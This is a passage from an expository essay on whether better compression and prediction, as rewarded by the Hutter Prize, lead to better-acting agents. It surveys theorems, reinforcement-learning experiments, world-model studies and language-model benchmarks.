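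r + γ × v(s′),

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they produce the same result in every such update. An agent that uses only those policies and functions can swap one model for the other without changing any of its calculations.

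For example, a delivery robot that turns left at a junction ends up in one of two streets, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If both streets are equally far from its destination, they might both have a value of 5. A model that gives the streets probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 wastes an average of 1.49 bits per left turn, but it still correctly values the turn at 5. If roadworks reduce the value of the second street to 1, the turn is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, but the model values it at 1.4.

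The more functions v a model has to handle, the fewer ways it can be wrong. In an environment with ten states and two actions, specifying all the transition probabilities takes 180 independent numbers. Grimm and his co-authors show that if a model must be value equivalent for both actions and five independent functions, at most 100 of those numbers remain free. With ten such functions, only the true model is left. A crude model can therefore be enough for an agent with one narrow goal, but an agent that must be ready for any goal needs an accurate one.

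They also prove that, among the models an agent can represent, the one with the lowest expected log loss may give wrong values even when another gives exactly the right ones. For their experiments, they collected data by taking random actions in small tasks such as navigating four connected rooms and catching a falling object. They fitted one model to minimize log loss and another to get the value updates right, planned with each, and tested the resulting policies. The value-equivalent models did better in both of these tasks, and their advantage was greatest when the models had the least capacity.

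Grimm and his co-authors suggest that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model instead of starting with the rules of the game. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observed that models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful for predictions and decisions.

A value-equivalent model still makes predictions, so value equivalence doesn't refute Hutter's claim that an agent in an unfamiliar environment needs to predict well. It does weaken the case for measuring prediction by the total size of a file. However, using value equivalence requires knowing something about the reward and the policies first. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as being able to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task, and enwik9 has no task to determine what can be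 ignored.

### Whether acting well requires a good model

Good action doesn't always require good prediction. A noughts and crosses player can follow a printed table of replies without predicting anything, so we can't infer that a bad predictor is a bad agent. Some researchers have tried to prove that agents do need models in more demanding settings.

The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which is the average number of bits the best code needs to record it.

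Suppose that in one state the regulator uses two responses that lead to different outcomes. If it used only the response whose outcome is more common overall, the entropy of the outcomes would fall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. The simplest optimal regulator also uses only one response in each state, so a rule can give its response for every state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

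That is a very weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the rule could prescribe the same response in every state. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators aren't models, but call these unnecessarily complex. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a real model has to make predictions that represent the system and that an agent can use. John Wentworth says Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics, and he proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*.

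Low entropy is also a poor definition of success. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gave the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clean them succeeds only sometimes, while one that does nothing gets the same dirty streets every time and therefore counts as optimal. Someone replied with a way to define an artificial outcome whose entropy falls as expected utility rises, but conceded that the original proof doesn't work for it.

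Wentworth's version adds a second piece of information, which determines the task and arrives only after the regulator has summarized what it knows about the system. A student preparing notes for an exam needs to write down only the answer if there is one possible question, but everything in the book if the questions could require any fact in it. Similarly, when every difference in what the regulator could know about the system changes the best action in some possible task, an optimal summary has to preserve everything the regulator has learned about the system.

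*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within some set of good states, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as new inputs arrive. But these beliefs may be trivial. A stone in a room that always stays between 19 and 25 degrees could count as believing that the temperature is in that range. The theorem applies to a wide range of agents because it requires little of a model.

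Richens and his co-authors prove something stronger about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see and reach from any other, and with transition probabilities that never change. A goal consists of up to n subgoals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate P with an error of at most

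√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))).

The method makes the agent choose between two predictions. To find out how often a button works, we give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then press the button 100 times, succeeding if the button works at most k times. Or it can turn right and then press the button 100 times, succeeding if it works more than k times. A competent agent turns right when k is small and left when k is large. If it switches at about k = 70, the button probably works about 70 percent of the time.

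With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075, and raising n to 10,001 lowers that bound to 0.0075. Richens and his co-authors also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

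A second theorem in the same paper shows that an agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. If one lever brings a prize with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the best choice is the same as if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5. So the agent can always choose correctly without its choices revealing either probability.

The main theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the estimates are less precise. Cifuentes also shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

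These results support Hutter's emphasis on prediction for agents that pursue many long-term goals. They count against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view, which Richens and his co-authors cite, that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal model because the world is its own best model. But they show that such agents need a model to act well. The case for the prize depends on the converse, that a better model leads to better action, and an agent with an accurate model may still plan badly.

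A model that is accurate in this sense may still compress poorly. If an event has a true probability of 0.001, the bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of 0.0047, so the recovered model might give the event a probability of zero. The log loss would then be infinite the first time the event happened. A compressor of ordinary text has to avoid this because so many names and phrases are rare, but a capable agent can ignore a rare event if doing so seldom makes it fail at a goal.

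### What the 2024 record is worth

The September 2024 record was 1,785,194 bytes smaller than the previous one, according to the Hutter Prize page. This is 14,281,552 bits, or about 0.014 bits for each character of enwik9. If all of the improvement came from better predictions, a gambler using them to bet on every character at fixed odds would finish with 2^14,281,552 times as much money as one using the previous record's predictions. That factor has about 4.3 million digits.

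The general bound guarantees far less. It depends on how many bits fx2-cmix, the winning program, still uses beyond the minimum, which nobody knows. If Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character were the limit for enwik9, fx2-cmix would waste about 0.286 bits per character, and the bound would guarantee nothing beyond ten characters. Even if it wasted only 0.014 bits, as much as the new record saved, the bound would guarantee nothing beyond about 200. These figures also apply only to encyclopedia text, which doesn't change in response to an agent's actions.

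To work out how much the saving would improve an agent's actions, one would first have to know which bits the program saved. The changes in fx2-cmix included a new order for the articles and a different treatment of markup, which are irrelevant to almost any agent. One would then need to choose a task with a reward and find the decisions where the new probabilities favour a different action. The improvement would also have to carry over from enwik9 to predicting the results of the agent's possible actions, and the agent would need a planner able to use it.

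The file size doesn't show how many of the saved bits would help an agent choose between actions. If one in a thousand did, that would be about 14,000 bits, enough to settle 14,000 yes-or-no questions where the agent had thought both answers equally likely. If all the savings came from markup and the order of the articles, an agent with the new predictor would most likely act as it did before.

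## Experiments on compressors, predictors and agents

Researchers can test how much a compressor helps an agent by building it into the agent and measuring the agent's reward. Joel Veness, Hutter and several colleagues did this twice, first with an agent that closely follows AIXI's design and then with one that uses compression quite differently.

### MC-AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented MC-AIXI, the first practical agent built from AIXI's theory. MC-AIXI replaces the universal mixture ξ with a compression method, context-tree weighting, and expectimax with a search that samples possible futures.

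Context-tree weighting predicts each bit from the bits just before it. A context tree is a rule for how far back to look. One tree might always use the last two bits, while another uses one bit if the last bit was 1 and three if it was 0. Each tree's predictions are based on how often 0 and 1 have followed each pattern. The method mixes the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth and gives simpler trees more weight, much as Solomonoff's predictor favours shorter programs. There are far too many trees to mix one by one, but the work of computing the exact mixture grows only in proportion to the depth. MC-AIXI used a maximum depth of between 32 and 96 bits, depending on the task.

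To choose an action, the agent simulates many possible futures by sampling from this predictor and averages their rewards. It runs more simulations of actions that did well in earlier ones, so with enough simulations its averages approach the expectimax values. In the experiments, it looked 2 to 12 steps ahead.

Veness and his co-authors tested MC-AIXI on eight small tasks, including mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and poker with a three-card deck, without telling it the rules. With enough experience and simulations, the agent came close to optimal play in all eight. This took about 5,000 steps in a maze of four cells and five million in poker. MC-AIXI did at least as well as two earlier agents wherever they could be compared. One of these, Active-LZ, whose predictor is based on Lempel-Ziv compression (the family that zip belongs to), learned much more slowly. But Active-LZ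 also plans differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the compressor.

In the Tiger task, there is gold behind one door and a tiger behind another. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 each time it listens for the tiger. Listening gives a report of the tiger's position that is correct 85 percent of the time. After one report, opening the more promising door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second report agrees with the first, the probability of being right rises to 97 percent and the expected reward for opening the door rises to about 6.7. The agent has to learn how reliable the reports are, which is a prediction problem, and recognize that it should listen again, which is a planning problem.

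A variant called Extended Tiger makes planning harder. The gold is worth 30, but the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before opening a door. Veness and his co-authors gave the same kind of predictor, with the same amount of experience, to a simpler planner, which compares possible next actions but assumes all later actions will be random.

| Task | Reward per step with tree search | Reward per step with the simpler planner |
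|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Four-cell maze | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grid of 16 cells | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Three-card poker | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The score of −0.97 is close to what an agent would get by listening forever. The agent probably did that, because opening a door at random is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 100 = −35, which gives a planner that expects random actions good reason to stay seated. In most of the other tasks, the planner hardly mattered. Veness and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks were modest, and learning an accurate model was harder than planning several steps ahead. Those tasks support Hutter's emphasis on prediction, but Extended Tiger shows that the score can depend heavily on the planner when the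 predictor stays the same.

The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent couldn't see the whole maze. The game has about 10^60 states. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and its score improved with more experience and more simulations. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

MC-AIXI falls short of AIXI in two ways. Its context trees can learn only patterns that depend on a limited stretch of recent history, and Veness and his co-authors thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. The agent also can't search far enough ahead to work out how useful an experiment would be, so they made it take random actions while it was learning. In some tasks, almost all of its actions were random at first.

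In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, Franz (2015) admired MC-AIXI's range but doubted that the approach could go far beyond such short-range patterns. He argued that AIXI had solved general intelligence mathematically and that the core remaining task was to make compression practical. He therefore proposed testing compressors on many simple sequences, with a limit on running time, and measuring how close each compressor comes to the shortest program for each sequence. If a sequence is 100 bits long, the shortest program has 20 bits and the compressor finds one with 40, the compressor scores (100 − 40)/(100 − 20) = 0.75. But such a measure would give both agents in Extended Tiger the same score.

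### Compress and Control

The second agent, from *Compress and Control* (Veness, Bellemare and colleagues, 2014), uses compressors to estimate how much reward will follow an action, without simulating the future. Hutter was again a co-author.

In the video game Pong, the agent hits a ball back and forth and gets 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. The agent keeps a separate compressor for each combination of an action and a later total reward. One compressor stores the screens on which the agent moved up and then won a point within about five seconds, and another stores those on which it moved up and then lost one. When a new screen appears, the agent checks how many extra bits each compressor would need to store it.

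Suppose moving up has led to 1 and −1 equally often. The compressor for winning screens needs 200 bits for the new screen, and the one for losing screens needs 203. The three-bit difference means the odds are eight to one in favour of winning the point, so moving up is worth 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × (−1) = 0.78. The agent does the same calculation for its other actions and usually takes the action with the highest value.

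Veness and colleagues proved that these estimates converge to the true values for a fixed policy in a suitable environment, if the compressors learn the right probabilities. In Pong, they tested an agent that changes its policy as it learns, which the proof doesn't cover. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so scores range from −21 to 21.

| Predictor | How the agent used it | Average score in Pong |
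|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pixels | Compress and Control | −17.87 |
| Lempel-Ziv | Compress and Control | −0.09 |
| Counts of small image patches | Compress and Control | 3.29 |
| SkipCTS | Compress and Control | Near-optimal |
| SkipCTS | Simulated futures with tree search | No better than −14 |

SkipCTS is a descendant of context-tree weighting, adapted to these video games. Compress and Control, the agent that used it to estimate values, played Pong almost perfectly, while the agent that used it to simulate the future played badly. In Q*bert and Freeway, the simulating agent did no better than random play. A simulation feeds each predicted screen into the next prediction, so small errors can accumulate. Compress and Control only has to distinguish screens that tend to precede winning from those that tend to precede losing. Veness and his co-authors thought it premature to draw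 general conclusions, but the same predictor clearly helped one agent far more than the other.

Neither of these experiments used a Hutter Prize winner. A more direct test of Hutter's argument would put each record-holding program into the same planner and check whether the reward rose with each record. The prize allows about 176 microseconds per byte. In the Pacman experiment, a percept took three bytes and the agent ran 500 four-step simulations per decision, which comes to 6,000 bytes, or about one second at that rate. That is feasible if the program can quickly return to its earlier state after each simulation, as context-tree weighting can.

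### Whether a more accurate model earns more

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart that has to balance a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They compared how accurately each model predicted the system's next state with the reward a planner earned when it used the model to choose actions.

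When Lambert and colleagues measured accuracy on data from expert performances, more accurate models tended to earn more reward. They found no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of possible states. This makes sense for the cart, because a planner that keeps the pole upright rarely needs to know what happens when the pole is lying flat.

They also looked for a model that predicts well but acts badly. They started with one that earned a reward of 176 on the pole task and adjusted only its last layer, about one percent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the test data improved slightly. Because they searched for this failure deliberately, the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary training. But even in ordinary training, the models that gave probabilities reached their highest reward well before their lowest prediction error, and their reward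 later fell while the error was still decreasing.

Giving more weight to errors near the path an expert would take helped when training data was scarce, but it requires knowing a good path before the agent has learned the task.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 46 papers that try to fix this mismatch. The most common approach was to train models to get values right, as in the value-equivalent models discussed earlier. Wei and colleagues call the relationship between learning a model and improving a policy "highly nuanced". For example, a planner may exploit a model's errors by choosing a plan because the model overrates it. Correcting the errors that mislead the planner would then help more than improving the model elsewhere.

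*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the location of the errors while keeping their total size nearly fixed. An agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the grid matter for this task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. The other six describe distractions, such as a light that switches on and off.

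One model made errors only about the distractions, while another also made errors about what mattered. Their total errors differed by about one percent, but the agent reached the goal 97 percent of the time with the first model and 37 percent with the second. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25, where −1 means that a smaller error always went with more success. It was −0.84 when Wang and colleagues counted only errors about what mattered.

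The planner in this experiment was designed to ignore the distractions, so errors about them couldn't affect its decisions. The result therefore shows how large the difference can be, not how large it usually is. Wang and his co-authors also knew in advance which numbers mattered, and their attempt to estimate this from a learned model failed. What matters can also change with the task. In a second task, a colour that had been a distraction determined which of two goals was safe, and models that had been equally useful now differed in usefulness.

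### World models that predict images

Robots and game-playing agents increasingly use world models, which learn from images to predict the results of actions. Many world models turn each image into a short list of numbers and predict the next list instead of every pixel. This saves computation but makes prediction error harder to interpret.

Suppose a robot has to move a block 20 centimetres, and the two available pushes would actually move it 7 and 5 centimetres. One model predicts 12 and 10. Both predictions are off by 5, so its average squared error is 25, but it correctly ranks the first push higher. Another model predicts 5 and 7. Its average squared error is only 4, but it ranks the wrong push higher.

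In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 300 possible plans from each starting position in 16 combinations of models and tasks. They measured the prediction error shared by all the plans and the error in the predicted differences between them. The shared error was larger in 14 combinations. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate experiment with another model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. Min and colleagues also ran 72 training runs with different objectives. Some made the predicted differences more accurate, but they couldn't confirm that this made the agents more successful.

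They also report a more extreme failure, in which removing the part of the training that keeps the lists of numbers varied cut the prediction error by a factor of about 10,000 but lowered success on every task. The model had learned to give different images nearly the same list, which made the lists easy to predict. A Hutter Prize entry couldn't fail this way because it must reproduce the original data, so the failure is an argument for Hutter's insistence on lossless compression.

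Task length can also reverse the ranking of models. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) tested three versions of a world model that guides a dot through two rooms. The least accurate version had about seven times the prediction error of the most accurate.

| Accuracy over one step | Success with a nearby goal | Success with a distant goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 78% | 80% |
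| Middle | 84% | 14% |
| Highest | 94% | 26% |

The more accurate models were more successful when the goal was nearby. But when it was distant, the least accurate model did by far the best, and the other two left the dot farther from the goal on average than random actions did. Singh trained each model only once and tested them in a single simple environment, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. The results still show why accurate one-step prediction may not be enough for planning many steps ahead.

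World models can still make agents more successful. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared agents with and without a world model in simulated buildings. In one task, the agent had to identify an object that might be partly hidden. A vision-language model succeeded 50.27 percent of the time on its own and 64.79 percent with the best world model, which also reduced the average number of steps from 6.24 to 4.06. The world model predicted the view from other positions, which helped the agent decide where to go and identify the object.

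Zhang and colleagues found that a video model's usefulness to an agent depended more on whether the predicted video followed the agent's intended actions than on how good it looked. Training on additional records of actions and their results helped more than switching to a more advanced video generator. Giving the agent more time to compare predicted futures also improved its performance. These findings support Hutter's claim that predicting the environment helps an agent act, but the predictions have to concern the agent's own possible actions, and an encyclopedia contains few records of actions and their results.

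*WorldArena* (2026) also reports that the commercial video models with the best visual scores showed limited gains on measures related to robot tasks. Neither benchmark directly tests the value of a saved bit, because visual quality isn't log loss. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that a model's ability to rank actions correctly is more informative than its pixel-level accuracy.

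A fair test of whether prediction helps would compare an agent that predicts before acting with an otherwise matched agent that chooses actions directly. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) reviewed the available benchmarks and found none that makes this comparison separately for each ability. Prediction should help most when objects are hidden or plans are long, and an average over all tasks could conceal this benefit.

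### Compression and the abilities of language models

The strongest evidence for Hutter's side comes from language models. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), which Hutter and Veness co-authored, combined such models with arithmetic coding. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, reduced enwik9 to 8.3 percent of its size, compared with 11.1 percent for the 2024 prize record. But the prize's rules also count the size of the model, which is 140GB at two bytes per parameter, so the total would be about 140 times the size of the original file.

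Chinchilla had learned mainly from text, yet it compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4 percent of their size and recorded speech to 16.4 percent. The specialized formats did worse, with PNG reaching 58.5 percent on the photographs and FLAC 30.3 percent on the speech. A good text predictor can therefore pick up patterns in different kinds of data after seeing a short stretch of that data. This is a kind of generality, but only in predicting fixed data.

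In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that compress better also score higher on tests. They compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area, they measured how many bits per character the models needed to compress related text, such as computer code for the programming tests. They used recently collected text to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on it.

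The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95 in each area, so a straight line accounted for roughly 90 percent of the variation in scores. This close fit is impressive because the models came from different organizations and varied in size and design. It also supports the idea that a small improvement in compression can be informative, at least when model size isn't penalized.

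The correlation doesn't show that compression alone determines ability, because larger models trained on more and better data tend to improve at both. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with the same log loss can differ in how well they adapt to new tasks. The linear relationship may also not hold for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed earlier results and found predictable improvement in only 39 percent of cases.

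In most of the benchmarks Huang and his co-authors used, the model gives an answer or writes a short program. It doesn't have to explore or recover from an earlier action, and someone else has already decided what counts as correct. Similarly, a written test can show that a student knows chemistry well, but not how the student would plan a month of experiments.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong map

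Hutter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he doesn't see "any difference between compression, understanding and prediction". Keyon Vafa and others have tested whether models that predict well also learn how the world behind their data works.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for journeys in New York City. The models chose a legal next turn almost every time. A model that had learned the street map should also allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination. A model trained on shortest routes passed this test only about 10 percent of the time. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its directions, they found streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets.

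These mistakes hardly mattered until the model had to take a detour. When the researchers forced one at about one turn in a hundred, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly 100 percent to about two thirds, though a driver with an accurate map could have found another way.

Models trained on random journeys did much better. They passed the test of equivalent routes about half the time and handled detours better, presumably because their training data showed the results of more unusual turns. This fits the earlier point about exploration, since data from good routes show little about what happens after a bad turn.

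Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test with planets. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on about ten million simulated sequences of planetary motion. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99 percent of their variation. The researchers then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, which follow from Newton's law of gravitation, but these predictions were poor. The formulas that best described them were nothing like Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

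A model can predict an orbit from its recent shape without representing the force that causes it. That works as long as the planet keeps following similar orbits, but an agent that fired a rocket engine would need to know how a new force changes the path.

Hutter could reply that these models weren't ideal compressors. A model can choose a legal turn nearly every time without having the lowest possible log loss. With enough data, a program that contained the real street map should compress the journeys better than one that had memorized a tangle of routes. Newton's law can likewise be written as a very short program. The experiments don't refute that argument, but they show that a practical predictor can become very accurate before it has learned the structure an agent would need.

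### Exploring unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires more action than most language-model tests. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score also depends on how efficiently the player acts. People can solve all the games.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of games, in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent under the scoring the foundation revised in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The models available in March could already predict text very well, so skill at prediction was not enough to do well at these games.

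The scores don't show why the gap closed. The newer models differ from the older ones in their training data, their training on tasks that reward success, and how they reason before acting. They may also predict better. To measure the effect of prediction, someone would have to improve a model's log loss while holding everything else fixed, or hold the predictor fixed and change the rest.

GPT-6 Astra's results come close to the second kind of test. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which uses OpenAI features to manage what information the model has available during a long game. The foundation uses the 62.7 percent score to compare it with other models. Both harnesses used the same model, so better compression by the model can't explain the 37-point difference. The second harness may have improved the model's predictions by giving it more useful information about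 its earlier moves, or it may have helped the model keep to a plan, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.
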